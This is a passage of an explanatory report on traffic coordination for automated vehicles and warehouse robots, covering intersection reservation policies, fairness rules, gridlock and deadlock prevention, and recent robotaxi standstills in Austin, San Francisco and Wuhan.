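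Suppose sorting never helped the side-road car in the timeline. Two main-road cars, due at 28 and 31 seconds, would already have reservations when the lock took effect, and they would keep them. The manager would refuse the next main-road car, due at 34 seconds, when it asked at 29 seconds. The side-road car would cross from 32 to 35 seconds, delaying the refused car by 1 second.

The theorem states that every car eventually gets a reservation under this policy if every car asks again after each refusal. Au's argument for it is in an appendix of proofs (2011).

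1. The cost rises for as long as a car waits, so it must eventually pass the threshold and lock.
2. In every batch, the manager serves the locked car with the highest cost first, so at least one locked car gets a reservation.
3. Only finitely many cars have a higher cost than the waiting car. Cars that arrive later have waited less, so they cannot overtake it.
4. After finitely many batches, the waiting car is therefore at the top and gets its reservation.

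The proof requires the waiting car, the cars ahead of it in its lane, and the cars with higher costs on other roads to keep sending requests. If a locked car's radio failed, the rule as stated would require the manager to keep the crossing clear for it indefinitely. The proof also assumes that no car stays inside the intersection forever. This assumption fails if the road beyond is full, so a network can still gridlock even if every intersection in it is live. The theorem also sets no limit on how long a car may wait.

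Au and colleagues tested the policy in simulation at an intersection with three lanes on each road. The main road carried between 72 and 2,200 vehicles per hour in each lane, and the side road 360, 540 or 720. They simulated an hour of traffic 100 times for each set of conditions. In heavy traffic, the new policy greatly reduced delays on the main road and increased those on the side road only slightly. With 540 vehicles per hour in each side-road lane and a very busy main road, the average delay across both roads was about 3.6 times as long under first come, first served as under the new policy.

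These experiments did not reproduce the starvation that the lock is meant to prevent. Only the first car in each lane could send requests, so cars on the main road lost the advantage of booking ahead. One side-road car could then hold up several on the main road, which is where the long delays occurred. The results show that batches improve the flow of unbalanced traffic, but only the theorem supports the claim that no side-road car starves. When traffic was equally heavy on both roads, the two policies performed almost identically. Batches were slightly better at 800 to 1,400 vehicles per hour per lane and slightly worse at the highest levels, perhaps because cars had to wait for the next batch.

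### Protocols that need no manager

A manager requires equipment at the intersection. VanMiddlesworth, Dresner and Stone (2008), in *Replacing the Stop Sign*, thought the cost would make AIM uneconomical in some places and proposed that cars coordinate among themselves. *A Knowledge-Based Analysis of Intersection Protocols* (Alpturer, Halpern and van der Meyden, 2024) works out what such cars can achieve. In each round of its model, the car at the front of each lane broadcasts its lane and intended exit, then either goes or waits.

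Their protocols depend on what a car knows, in an exact sense: a car knows a fact if that fact is true in every situation consistent with its memory and sensor readings. A car goes only if it knows both of these things:

- It is at the front of its lane.
- Either a shared policy, such as a traffic light, permits its move, or its move is compatible with those of all the cars that are going under the policy and all the higher-priority cars that are going without its permission.

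The lanes take turns having the highest priority, and the other lanes rank below it in a fixed order. Each car can therefore calculate what the higher-priority cars will do without waiting for them to announce a decision. Suppose there is no traffic light and the four drivers who deadlocked by yielding to the right use this protocol instead. All four are going straight, and South has the highest priority this round.

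| Car, in order of priority | What it can work out | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| South | Nobody has higher priority | Go |
| East | Its path crosses South's | Wait |
| North | South will go and East will not, and its path is clear of South's | Go |
| West | Its path crosses those of South and North | Wait |

East has the highest priority in the next round, so East and West go, and all four cars have crossed in two rounds.

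Cars act more cautiously when a transmitter may be broken. Suppose South is turning right and North hears nothing from the east lane. The lane may be empty or hold a car that cannot broadcast. Such a car could go straight while South turns, crossing North's path, so North waits. If the lane is empty, North loses a round, but waiting in such cases prevents any collision with a silent car.

Alpturer and colleagues prove that these protocols are safe if the cars share a clock and always know what the policy permits and which lane has priority. The protocols are also live if the policy permits every possible move again and again, as a traffic light does. Rotating priority can guarantee liveness without a traffic light. At an intersection with four incoming lanes, the car at the front of any lane has the highest priority at least once every four rounds and can then go, so it waits at most three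 rounds, however busy the other roads are. This is stronger than the theorem about locks, which guarantees a turn but sets no time limit.

Alpturer and colleagues also prove that their protocol is optimal in a limited sense. They compare two protocols, given the same arrivals, at the first round in which they behave differently. One protocol is better if it sends every car that the other sends in that round, and at least one more. No protocol that uses the same information is better than theirs by this measure, even when transmitters fail. Because the comparison ignores later rounds, it does not show that the protocol minimises average delay. They also prove that if cars exchange no messages, a protocol that is essentially a traffic light is optimal. Radio helps because a car that knows where the others are going can use gaps that a traffic light would leave unused.

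All of this assumes that receivers work, that no car breaks down and blocks its lane, and that no car breaks the rules to cross sooner. Alpturer and colleagues leave rule-breaking for future work.

### Arrival order, waiting time and money

This comparison of rules for choosing who goes next covers the first minute of the timeline, with 20 main-road cars and the one side-road car, and ignores the time that cars lose by braking. The Gini coefficient is 0 if all 21 cars have the same delay and close to 1 if one car has all the delay. For the longest-wait rule and the auctions, the comparison assumes that the manager has promised A its slot but has not yet answered B.

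| Rule | Longest delay | Average delay | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| First request first | 60 s and rising | 2.9 s and rising | 0.95 |
| First request first, with a lock after 26.5 s | 32 s | 1.6 s | 0.95 |
| Longest wait first | 2 s | 0.14 s | 0.92 |
| Auction, side-road car outbids B | 2 s | 0.14 s | 0.92 |
| Auction, main-road cars always bid more | 60 s and rising | 2.9 s and rising | 0.95 |

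The Gini coefficient is nearly the same under the best and worst rules, because at least 19 cars have no delay under each rule. The longest delay shows starvation much more clearly. *FairSCOSCA* (2026), a study of traffic signals along main roads, reports the Gini coefficient and the longest delay along with total and average delay. It also compares cars that start on the main road with cars that start on side roads. One of its controllers reduced both the average delay and the inequality of delays for the side-road cars.

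Strict arrival order is another way to be fair, but it can waste time. Suppose two main-road cars and two side-road cars arrive almost together, in alternating order. A car can enter 1 second after another from its own road but must wait 3 seconds after one from the other road. In arrival order, the four cars enter at 0, 3, 6 and 9 seconds, an average of 4.5. If the second main-road car goes before the first side-road car, they enter at 0, 1, 4 and 5 seconds, an average of 2.5, and the first side-road car enters only 1 second later than it would have in arrival order.

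*Intervention Strategies for Fairness and Efficiency at Autonomous Single-Intersection Traffic Flows* (Ghori, Adil and colleagues, 2025) calls such a change of order a reversal. Reversals let cars cross in tight groups called platoons, and forbidding reversals breaks the platoons up. The paper's central controller plans all the cars' movements together and adds a penalty for each reversal, so its operator can choose how much speed to give up to keep cars in order.

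Giving priority to cars that have waited longer prevents starvation only if the priority keeps growing. *Fair and Safe* (2025) describes a controller that stops increasing it after 10 time steps, so that no car gets too much preference. Each step lasts 0.05 seconds, so a car that has waited half a second gets as much credit for waiting as one that has waited a minute. The controller also takes into account how often each car has recently had its turn, but typically over only 2.5 seconds. The cost function of Au and colleagues has no such limit, and their proof depends on that.

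Unlike the other rules, auctions take into account that a delay matters more to some passengers than to others. But they also bring back starvation. *Coordination of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) warns that some cars may never win and could wait indefinitely. *Online Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for Traffic Intersection Auctions* (2020) explains that if the manager holds a separate auction each time, cars that lose one round may have to compete with new arrivals in the next. Even a car that bids high may not cross immediately. In the table, the side-road car outbids B but still waits 2 seconds for A, because the manager has already promised A its slot.

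The rules also differ in how much a car can gain by lying. Dresner and Stone argue that cars have no reason to misreport when they will arrive or how fast, but their system gives priority to lanes with emergency vehicles, and an ordinary car could pretend to be one. They suggest a secret key to prevent this. A manager that ranks cars by waiting time can measure the wait directly, but one that runs an auction has to rely on bids, because only the passengers know what their time is worth.

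The honesty of those bids depends on what the winner pays. Suppose going first is worth 30 cents to one passenger and 20 cents to another. If winners pay their own bid, the first passenger does better to bid 21 cents than 30. If they pay the highest losing bid, the first passenger pays 20 cents either way and gains nothing by bidding less than 30. The calculation is harder when several cars can win together. Liao (2021), in *Modular autonomous intersection management simulation for stochastic and priority auction paradigms*, tested a third rule, where winners pay for the delay they cause others. In his simulations, this rule encouraged honest bids more than the other two. Combined with letting several cars win at once, it also significantly reduced delay weighted by the value of each passenger's time.

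An auction can be unfair to people with little money even when everyone bids honestly. Liao suggests that the state could give each driver non-transferable credits and renew them periodically. *Today Me, Tomorrow Thee* (2019) replaces money with "karma", whose total stays constant. Drivers gain karma by giving way and can use it later to go first. In *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (2022), Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues prove that such a system has a Nash equilibrium in which the pattern of bidding stays steady. They also show that it can be efficient and fair among similar agents who plan ahead. Earning karma by waiting should make starvation less likely, but the equilibrium does not guarantee a limit on how long any one car waits.

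### Human drivers and cars that break the plan

Dresner and Stone's pure first come, first served policy keeps every light red, so a person who could not send requests would wait forever. For mixed traffic, they added ordinary traffic lights. The manager treats every tile that a car from a green-lit lane might use as taken, whether or not a car is there. An automated car facing a red light may still reserve a path through the remaining tiles. Every lane gets a green light in turn, so human drivers cannot starve.

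The lights can give green to a whole direction or to a single lane at a time. Dresner and Stone simulated both. With half the cars under human control, giving green to a whole direction made automated cars slightly faster than human drivers, who were no worse off than at normal lights. With only 5% human drivers, giving green to one lane at a time left more of the intersection free and sharply reduced the average delay. But human drivers had to wait while the light served twelve lanes in turn, and in light traffic they waited longer than at an ordinary traffic light. Dresner and Stone accept this longer wait because the other 95% gain so much, although it puts most of the remaining delay on a small minority.

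Liao tries to include human drivers in the booking system. A display in the car would show them the path and speed to follow, and the manager would allow for their errors by reserving tiles with a probability instead of completely. Two cars could reserve the same tile if the chance that both would be on it at once stayed below a set limit. Using driver errors measured in a simulator, Liao found that this could reduce delay significantly even with fewer than 20% automated cars. The scheme explicitly accepts a non-zero probability of a crash, which he says has made transport agencies reluctant to fund such research.

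A manager must also be more cautious when communication is slow. In *Crossroads*, Andert (2017) built a one-tenth-scale intersection for cars 57 centimetres long that travelled at up to 3 metres per second. A command could take 150 milliseconds to arrive, during which a car moved up to 45 centimetres, so a manager allowing for this delay would treat each car as nearly twice its real length. Andert's manager instead tells each car when to carry out its command, so the delay doesn't make the car's position uncertain as long as the command arrives by then. This cut the average wait by 24% on the scale model. In a separate simulation, the system had 1.36 times the throughput of AIM, measured as vehicles per second divided by average delay.

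Reservations cannot prevent mechanical failures such as a burst tyre. In AIM, cars pass so close together that they ignore their own collision warnings inside the intersection. When Dresner and Stone simulated a breakdown at an intersection with six lanes in each direction, more than 70 cars crashed if there were no emergency measures. When the intersection manager stopped granting reservations and warned every car, an average of one or two crashed.

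R2IM, a system from Arizona State University, uses cameras to detect a "rogue" car that departs from its plan, and it schedules crossings far enough apart for other cars to avoid the rogue. According to the university's *Smart transportation systems need to reckon with rogues*, researchers introduced 500 faults into 20 hours of simulated traffic. Of these, 110 could have caused an accident, but there were no collisions. The researchers also tested the system with one-tenth-scale cars. R2IM returns to normal operation once the rogue car has left or been removed. Dresner and Stone's manager refuses every request after a crash, and they leave how to restart traffic to future work.

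## Preventing gridlock across road networks and robot fleets

An intersection can guarantee a car its turn, but the car can use that turn only if there is room on the road beyond. Where intersections are close together, the queue at one can stretch back to the one before it. If several queues block one another in a ring, none of them can move, however well each intersection works.

### Four full streets around a block

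Suppose four one-way streets run clockwise around a city block, each with room for 12 cars. At each corner, a driver can turn right to stay on the ring or drive straight on to leave it. All four streets are full, and the first car in each queue is waiting to turn right into the next street, so no car can move.

```
north street (full)  ───►  east street (full)
        ▲                          │
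        │                          ▼
west street (full)   ◄───  south street (full)
```

None of the 48 cars can move, although the intersections are empty and nothing has broken down. This can happen even if every intersection runs the batch policy with locking, because a reservation doesn't make room on the next street.

The first car on the north street could end the standstill by driving straight on instead of turning, which would leave an empty space behind it. The next car would move into that space and leave another, so the gap would travel backwards along the north street, then the west street, and on around the ring. After one lap, each of the other 47 cars would have moved forward one space. A single gap is enough to keep a ring moving, though slowly, and most methods of preventing gridlock ensure that a gap remains.

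### Hard and soft gridlock

Au and colleagues analyse such rings in a simplified road network where each position holds one car. In each time step, a car chooses one of the positions it could legally enter next. It moves there only if the position is empty, the car has the right of way and no competing car gets the position instead. Cars disappear when they reach their destinations. In this model, a group of cars can be in any of three kinds of gridlock.

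| Kind of gridlock | Which positions are full | What could end it |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | Every position that any car in the group could legally enter next | Nothing the cars can do |
| Soft, with fixed routes | The position each car has chosen next, so that the cars form a ring | One car takes a different exit |
| Soft, with flexible routes | Every next position that any car in the group would accept | One car accepts a detour it had ruled out |

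The ring of cars around the city block is a soft gridlock with fixed routes. If the drivers were willing to go straight on, but the streets ahead were also full of cars stuck in the same jam, it would be a soft gridlock with flexible routes.

Au and colleagues prove that hard gridlock cannot occur in a network where a car can get from any position to any other. Each car in a stuck group then has a path to a destination, and destinations are always empty because the proof assumes that cars disappear when they arrive. Somewhere along that path, a car in the group must have an exit that the group does not occupy, which contradicts the definition of hard gridlock. Most real road networks are connected in this way, so hard gridlock should be rare. However, the proof fails if the cars are all queuing for a full car park, because their destination is not empty.

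For cars with fixed routes, a second theorem guarantees that every car reaches its destination under three further conditions:

- Traffic control is "open", meaning that a car which keeps asking for a position whenever it is empty eventually gets the right of way.
- Competition for each position is fair in the scheduling sense, so a car that keeps choosing a position eventually enters it.
- No soft gridlock with fixed routes ever forms.

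The proof by Au and colleagues follows the chain of cars ahead of any waiting car. Without a ring, the chain cannot return to a car it has already passed, so it must end at a car with an empty position in front of it. The first two conditions ensure that this car eventually moves. The car behind it can then move, and so on back to the car at the start of the chain.

A third theorem covers cars that can change their routes. It requires that no soft gridlock with flexible routes ever forms. The cars must also never revisit a position, and must eventually use an acceptable exit that keeps becoming free.

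Both theorems assume that gridlock does not form, so they show that nothing else can stop the traffic, but not how to prevent gridlock. Au and colleagues leave that mechanism for others to devise, but suggest laws requiring automated cars to change route after being stuck for too long. This would free the ring around the block as long as one of the streets leading out of it had room.

### Rules of the Road

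Cai and colleagues' protocol guarantees progress by limiting how many cars are on the roads. It applies to a grid of streets with traffic lights at every intersection and at most two lanes in each direction. All cars follow the same procedure in each time step.

1. **Precedence.** A car takes its turn after the cars ahead of it on the same road, and cars side by side have equal precedence. Since this order depends only on how far along the road each car is, it can never form a loop.
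2. **Intention.** The car picks the action that does best on a ranked list of ten rules, with safety and traffic law above progress. One rule keeps it out of an intersection that it could not clear before the light turns red.
3. **Conflict requests.** If the car intends to change lanes and this conflicts with the plans of a car beside or behind it, it sends that car a request. It may not do so if the other car could not make enough room even by braking as hard as possible.
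4. **Tokens.** A car gains one token for every step in which it makes no progress, and its count returns to zero when it moves forward. The car with the most tokens wins the conflict, and identity numbers break ties.
5. **Action.** A car that receives a request and loses must brake. The winner may change lanes if the move is still safe.

Suppose car A has to move into the left lane before its turn, and car B is beside it in that lane. A has made no progress for three steps and B has just moved forward, so A has three tokens and B has none, and B brakes to let A in. If B had been stuck for five steps, it would have gone first and its count would have dropped to zero. Any car that took B's place would also have no tokens, because it would have just moved forward, so A would get its turn. The tokens serve the same purpose as the record of who ate last in Lehmann and Rabin's courteous version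 of the dining philosophers.

Each car also keeps a braking plan in reserve. At the start of a step, every car can brake to a stop without hitting anything. The protocol permits only actions that leave every car able to do this, and braking is always one of them. The same holds at every later step, so the cars never collide, however dense the traffic is.

Progress requires sparse traffic, which Cai and colleagues define as

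```
N  <  M − 1
```

where N is the number of cars in the whole network and M is the number of positions in its smallest loop, not counting those inside intersections. If the ring around the city block is the smallest loop, M is 48, so the network may contain at most 46 cars. The limit would be the same in a city with ten thousand such blocks, because the protocol does nothing to stop every car in the city from heading for the same one.

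The proof starts with the roads where cars leave the network and works backwards. These roads keep clearing, so the roads that lead into them can clear too. In a loop of streets, this reasoning has no starting point unless there is an empty space. The car behind the space can then move, followed by the one behind it. One empty space in each loop is enough for the proof, and the sparse limit leaves at least two.

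Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the limit is very cautious. They also simulated denser traffic, with 100 runs of 250 time steps on each of three maps, and saw no collisions or deadlocks. On average, 77% of the cars reached their destinations on a straight road, 36% on a grid of small blocks and 43% on a grid of large ones. New cars kept entering, so many of the cars that hadn't arrived were probably still on their way, but the runs were too short to show that every car would eventually arrive.

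Both guarantees also assume that messages never fail, and the model leaves out pedestrians and cyclists. Cai and colleagues list preventing deadlock in full loops as future work.

### Zone control and the banker's algorithm

A warehouse or factory can run far closer to capacity than this, because one computer can control where every vehicle goes. A common method is zone control, which divides the routes into zones and allows only one vehicle in each at a time. This prevents collisions, but a vehicle keeps its zone until the next one is free, so vehicles can still block one another.

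In *On the liveness of guidepath-based, zone-controlled dynamically routed, closed traffic systems*, Roszkowska and Reveliotis call a state live if every vehicle can reach every zone and will always be able to. They also describe an "impending deadlock", in which vehicles can still move but every possible sequence of moves ends in deadlock. A controller that checks only whether the next zone is empty would not detect this in time.

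Dijkstra's banker's algorithm, the best-known look-ahead test, grants a request only if the resulting state is "safe" as Coffman and colleagues define it. The name comes from a banker who lends only if every customer could still finish their business and repay.

Suppose a narrow aisle has three zones, A, B and C, from west to east, with a depot at each end that has room for every vehicle. Vehicle 1 is in zone A, heading east. Vehicle 2 is in the west depot, also heading east, and vehicle 3 is in the east depot, heading west. When a vehicle requests a zone, the controller simulates granting the request. It looks for a vehicle that could reach its destination while the others stood still, removes that vehicle from the calculation and repeats the search. It grants the request only if this process removes every vehicle.

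| Request | Positions in the aisle if granted | Vehicles that could finish | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle 3 asks for C | 1 in A, 3 in C | None, because 1 needs C while 2 and 3 need A | Refuse |
| Vehicle 1 asks for B | 1 in B | 1, then 2, then 3 | Grant |
| Vehicle 2 asks for A | 1 in B, 2 in A | 1, then 2, then 3 | Grant |
| Vehicle 3 asks for C again | 1 in B, 2 in A, 3 in C | None, because 1 needs C while 2 and 3 need B | Refuse |

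Zone C was empty both times vehicle 3 requested it. Granting the first request would have created an impending deadlock. Either vehicle could still have entered zone B, but the two would then have met head-on.

The calculation is small because, with n vehicles, the controller checks at most n(n + 1)/2 routes per request, which is 6 for three vehicles and 5,050 for a hundred. The guarantee holds only if the controller knows each vehicle's route and each vehicle has a place to go where it doesn't block the others.

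The banker's algorithm does not prevent starvation. If eastbound vehicles keep arriving before the aisle is empty, the controller can grant all their requests and refuse vehicle 3 every time. To prevent this, the controller would need another rule, such as holding back new eastbound vehicles once vehicle 3 has waited a set time.

The controller also refuses some harmless requests. Suppose the aisle has two parallel middle zones, one for each direction, so vehicles can pass each other. If vehicle 1 is in A and vehicle 3 asks for C, the controller refuses because neither vehicle could finish while the other stood still. But if both moved into the middle, each would free the zone the other needed.

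In some systems without depots, vehicles stay on the routes all the time. Roszkowska and Reveliotis therefore look for an arrangement that can replace the state in which every vehicle is parked. They call an arrangement "chained" if each vehicle is on a loop where all the vehicles face the same way, and the loops connect through shared or empty zones. The number of vehicles also matters. One example is a network of 20 zones, two of which are bridges, meaning that each is the only link between two parts of the network.

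| Number of vehicles | Result |
|---|---|
| 18 or more | No state is live |
| 17 | Even a chained arrangement may not be live |
| 16 or fewer | A state is live exactly when the vehicles can reach a chained arrangement |

With 16 vehicles, at least two zones outside the bridges are empty. One empty zone lets the vehicles on a loop move round, and the second lets a vehicle cross into another loop. These vehicles can fill 80% of the network, whereas the cars in Cai and colleagues' protocol must all be able to fit into the smallest loop with space to spare. The vehicles can be packed more densely because a supervisor can refuse any move that would fill a loop.

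Roszkowska and Reveliotis had no efficient way to test whether vehicles can reach a chained arrangement from an arbitrary state. Their practical supervisor therefore permits only chained arrangements and those in which a single vehicle is crossing between loops. Its running time grows polynomially with the size of the network instead of exponentially, but it also blocks some harmless moves.

*From Real-Time Planning to Reliable Execution* (Cao, 2026) reports that industrial fleets commonly use zone control and similar rules, partly because their safety logic is easy to certify. But scheduling dozens of tasks can take tens of seconds. The rules also waste space because they often have to allocate zones for the worst case. They depend on layouts that engineers design by hand.

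### Priority inheritance with backtracking

In a large warehouse, a computer has to find routes for hundreds of robots as new tasks arrive. Researchers call this problem multi-agent path finding and represent the floor as a network of positions. In each time step, a robot stays where it is or moves to a neighbouring position. Two robots may not occupy the same position or swap places.

*Priority Inheritance with Backtracking for Iterative Multi-agent Path Finding* (Okumura, Machida and colleagues, 2019) describes PIBT, a method that plans one step at a time.

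1. A robot's priority rises by 1 in every step until it reaches its destination, and then drops below that of every robot still travelling.
2. Starting with the highest priority, each robot asks for the neighbouring position closest to its destination.
3. If a robot with lower priority is standing there, it inherits the higher priority and chooses its own next position immediately. It may have to push another robot in the same way.
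4. If the pushed robot has nowhere to go, it reports this to the robot that pushed it, which tries its next-best position. This is the backtracking.

Suppose a high-priority robot needs to move into a low-priority robot's position, and the low-priority robot can only leave through the position of a medium-priority robot. Without priority inheritance, the medium-priority robot would choose its move before the low-priority one and could stay where it was, leaving the other two stuck. With inheritance, the low-priority robot chooses before the medium-priority one and makes it move out of the way.

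PIBT guarantees that every robot reaches its destination if every two neighbouring positions lie on a loop of at least three positions. The robot with the highest priority can then always take its next step, because if the loop is full, all the robots on it can shift round together. It therefore follows a shortest path to its destination. When it arrives, its priority drops and another robot takes over the highest priority. This gives a time limit:

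```
time until every robot has arrived at least once  ≤  D × n
```

Here n is the number of robots and D is the length of the shortest path between the two positions farthest apart. On an open floor of 20 by 20 positions, D is 38, so 100 robots need at most 100 × 38 = 3,800 steps, or about an hour at one step per second.

Each step takes little computation. On a grid where robots can move in four directions, the computation per step grows only slightly faster than the number of robots, n, and roughly as n log n for very large fleets.

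Dead ends violate the condition about loops. Suppose robot X is at the closed end of a narrow aisle and needs to get out, while robot Y is next to it and needs to reach the end. If Y has the higher priority, it pushes X, but X has nowhere to go, so neither moves. Both priorities then rise by 1, so Y stays ahead and the robots remain stuck. If X had the higher priority, Y would back out and X could leave. *Deadlock-Free Method for Multi-Agent Pickup and Delivery Problem Using Priority Inheritance* (2022) gives other examples of PIBT deadlocking and uses temporary priorities to deal with them.

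The theorem also doesn't guarantee that all the robots are at their destinations at the same time. A robot that has arrived has low priority, so others may push it away. Okumura and colleagues saw this cause livelock in their experiments. This matters little in a warehouse where robots get a new task as soon as they finish one, but it could keep a fleet from parking at the end of a shift.

Many warehouse robots have to turn on the spot before they can drive in a new direction. Tao, Yu and Hu (2026), in *Scalable Iterative Multi-Agent Path Finding under Turn Constraints*, explain that this breaks PIBT's assumption that a pushed robot leaves its position in the next step. A robot facing the wrong way spends that step turning in place, so robots can end up waiting for one another in a loop. Tao and colleagues add one mechanism that detects robots blocking each other and makes one of them yield,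 and another that uses the history of pushes to break up livelocks. Their method solved problems with up to 1,000 robots within seconds, and they tested it on TurtleBot4 robots. Its high success rate on standard test problems is evidence that it avoids deadlock, but weaker evidence than PIBT's theorem for robots that do not need to turn.

*Enhancing PIBT via Multi-Action Operations* (2025) describes a method that plans sequences of three actions, such as driving forward, turning and driving forward again. Its computing time grows with the number of sequences it considers.

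### Keeping the order when robots run late

These plans assume that robots move in sync, but real robots slip, stop for people and lose contact with the network. The computer could make every robot wait until all the others have finished each step, but *From Discrete Plans to Real-World Execution* (2025) points out that the whole fleet would then move at the pace of its slowest robot. A more common solution is an action dependency graph, which keeps the order of the actions in the plan but discards their timing.

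Each action in the plan is a node in the graph, and an arrow runs from each action to any action that must wait for it. In an example from *Should I Replan?* (2026), a red robot must move from position D to F before a blue robot can move from C to D. If the red robot is a minute late, the blue one waits at C for a minute, and robots whose actions do not depend on either of them carry on.

*A Holistic Architecture for Monitoring and Optimization of Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2025) states that execution is safe however long the delays are, as long as each is finite and the plan contains no collisions, swaps or cycles. A cycle is a move in which robots fill a loop and all shift round at once. During execution, each robot in the loop would have to wait for the one ahead to leave first, so none could start. Without cycles, each action waits only for earlier ones, so the waits cannot form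 a loop and some robot can always proceed.

This conflicts with PIBT, whose main theorem allows robots to shift round a full loop together. Okumura and colleagues also provide a version that forbids such moves. It keeps the same time limit but requires at least one empty position and a map that stays connected if any single position is removed. *Time-Independent Planning for Multiple Moving Agents* (2020) adapts PIBT to robots without a common clock and requires the same kind of map. *CREST* (2026), a method for rearranging warehouse shelves, avoids the problem by using only plans that would stay collision-free if a move came one step late. Such plans never produce loops in the graph.

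A robot that breaks down for good violates the condition that delays are finite. Every action that depends on it, directly or indirectly, waits until somebody removes the robot or the computer makes a new plan. Even short delays can waste time, because a robot that reaches an empty crossing has to wait if the plan put a late robot first. *BTPG-max* (2025) looks for crossings where either robot could go first without creating a deadlock, and leaves the order there open until one of the robots arrives.

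Cao's system, SCALE, is for fleets that mix small carriers with large forklifts. These vehicles can collide even if they are in different positions, so the system calculates the area each one sweeps as it moves, plus a safety margin. If the areas for two actions overlap, one action must finish before the other starts. Cao proves that vehicles that follow this order neither collide nor deadlock, provided that the plan is feasible and puts the actions in a consistent order. The proof covers executing a plan, not finding a feasible one.

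Building the graph requires comparing the actions of every pair of robots. For 100 robots with 10 planned actions each, that is 495,000 comparisons. SCALE commits each robot to only a limited number of steps at a time, then checks whether the remaining planned steps would form a loop. If so, it replans for the robots in the loop and any idle ones in their way. Some learned policies similarly use a planner when a group stalls.

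Cao reports more than 30% higher throughput, with no collisions or deadlocks, across simulations and industrial deployments, including three days in a warehouse. Three days is enough to show that the system works in normal conditions, but not that it can handle rare combinations of delays.

### Fleets from different makers

A hospital may have delivery robots from one company and cleaning robots from another, each with its own control software. Open-RMF, an open-source framework for such buildings, connects them through a shared traffic schedule. Each fleet's adapter posts where its robots are going and when. If two routes conflict, the fleets negotiate, with one proposing a route for its robot and the next offering a route that fits around it. They repeat this with the fleets going in different orders, and a judging program then picks one of the complete sets of routes.

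This resembles prioritised planning, in which each robot plans around those that planned before it. Okumura and colleagues note that in some cases every fixed order of robots fails.

Negotiation also works only if robots can change their plans. Open-RMF can include a fleet that reports its movements but takes no instructions, and the other fleets have to avoid it. Open-RMF allows at most one such fleet in a shared space. If robots from two such fleets met in a narrow corridor, neither could be told to back up.

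VDA 5050, a standard from Germany's automotive and mechanical engineering associations, instead lets a single control system direct vehicles from several makers by defining the messages they exchange with it. An order to a vehicle lists the points and stretches of a route and divides them into a part the vehicle may drive now and a part it may not enter until the control system releases that part.

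VDA 5050 does not specify how the control system decides what to release. In the narrow aisle, it could send valid messages releasing zone A to vehicle 1 and zone C to vehicle 3, creating the impending deadlock that the banker's algorithm prevents. Vehicles that comply with the standard can therefore work under one controller, but whether they keep moving depends on how that controller plans.

Rival robotaxi companies could share a protocol without sharing a controller. In a 2023 version of their work, Cai and colleagues call their protocol a "behavioral contract" and say it makes it possible to assign blame, which could help competitors after a crash. But their guarantees hold only if every agent follows the contract, so one company that kept its own rules would invalidate them for everyone.

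Competition also gives companies a reason to cheat. The proofs assume each car's token count is correct. A company whose cars overstated their counts could win every dispute over a lane change, and an honest competitor's cars could starve. Nearby cars can see whether another car has been moving, so they could check its count, but the companies would have to agree on what to do about a false one.

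## Standstills among deployed robotaxis

In early November 2026, robotaxis from two rival companies stopped nose to nose on a street in Austin, Texas. Other robotaxis have stopped because a company lost contact with its fleet, because too many cars requested help at once, or because they were caught in a traffic jam. The stopped cars look much the same in each case, but the remedies differ. The table sorts the main incidents by known or suspected cause.

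| Cause | Incident | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Cars blocked one another | Three Waymos on a San Francisco street | A technician moved one of them |
| Cars blocked one another | Tesla Cybercab between two Waymos, Austin, November 2026 | Not reported |
| Lost contact with servers | Cruise, San Francisco, 28 June 2022 | Staff drove the cars to their depot |
| Lost contact with servers (suspected) | Apollo Go, Wuhan, 31 March 2026 | Police and company staff went out to the cars |
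| Too many requests for remote help | Waymo, San Francisco, 20 December 2025 | Most cars drove on, and crews retrieved about 60 |
| Surrounding traffic jam | Waymo, San Francisco, 4 July 2026 | Crews towed several cars with flat batteries |

### Cars that block one another

*Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* (Alvarez, 2026) bases its account of the Austin standoff on posts by Chase Dowling, who was riding in the Cybercab, Tesla's robotaxi. A Waymo turned right into the wrong lane and stopped facing the Cybercab, and a second Waymo came up behind. The Cybercab could not go forward or back until one of the Waymos moved.

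If the first Waymo could have reversed, this was not a deadlock in the strict sense, because one car could have ended it alone. Dowling's posts do not show whether it could, or how long the standoff lasted. Each company's remote staff could have advised only its own cars. A shared traffic schedule, like those that link mixed robot fleets inside buildings, would have let the companies agree on which car should back up. Such meetings will become more common as fleets grow. If two companies each double the number of cars on the same streets, their cars will meet about four times as often.

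Cars from a single company can also block one another. InsideEVs' *Causing “Waymo” Problems Than Necessary!* describes a video of three Waymos on a steep, narrow street in San Francisco. Two had touched, the third had stopped facing the other way, and none seemed to have passengers. A person who appeared to be a Waymo technician got into one car and moved it, which made room for another to drive off.

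One move was enough to end the standstill, as it would be for a ring of cars that each wait for the next. But the contact between the first two cars suggests another explanation. According to InsideEVs, a Waymo that detects an abnormal force makes a controlled stop while remote staff review its sensor data. If that happened here, two of the cars were waiting for staff and the third was stuck in front of them. A better right-of-way rule would then have helped only if it had prevented the contact.

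### Losing contact with the company's servers

A fault in a fleet's shared computers can stop dozens of cars at once. Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, lost contact with cars in San Francisco at least four times in May and June 2022, according to *When Self-Driving Cars Won't Drive*, a summary of reporting by Wired. On 18 May, Cruise lost contact with its entire fleet for 20 minutes and could not reach the passengers. On 28 June, it lost contact with nearly 60 cars for 90 minutes, and at least a dozen of them stalled in a single intersection. Staff could not steer the cars remotely, so they had to drive them back to the depot in person.

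In a wait-for graph of this failure, every arrow would point from a car to the server. The graph would have no loop, so turn-taking rules could not have prevented the failure. The cars needed either a more reliable connection or a way to get off the road without a connection.

A larger failure hit Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, in Wuhan on 31 March 2026. At 8:57 p.m., police began receiving reports of cars blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) reports that a traffic officer put the number of cars at 100 or more. The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to step out into heavy traffic, and local media reported that some stayed inside for nearly two hours.

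In Jiemian News' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, one passenger said his car had stopped on an elevated section of Wuhan's Third Ring Road. Customer service did not answer his calls, and about half an hour later the car played a recorded message attributing the stop to a "network issue". Police reported no injuries, although videos showed other vehicles rear-ending some of the stopped cars.

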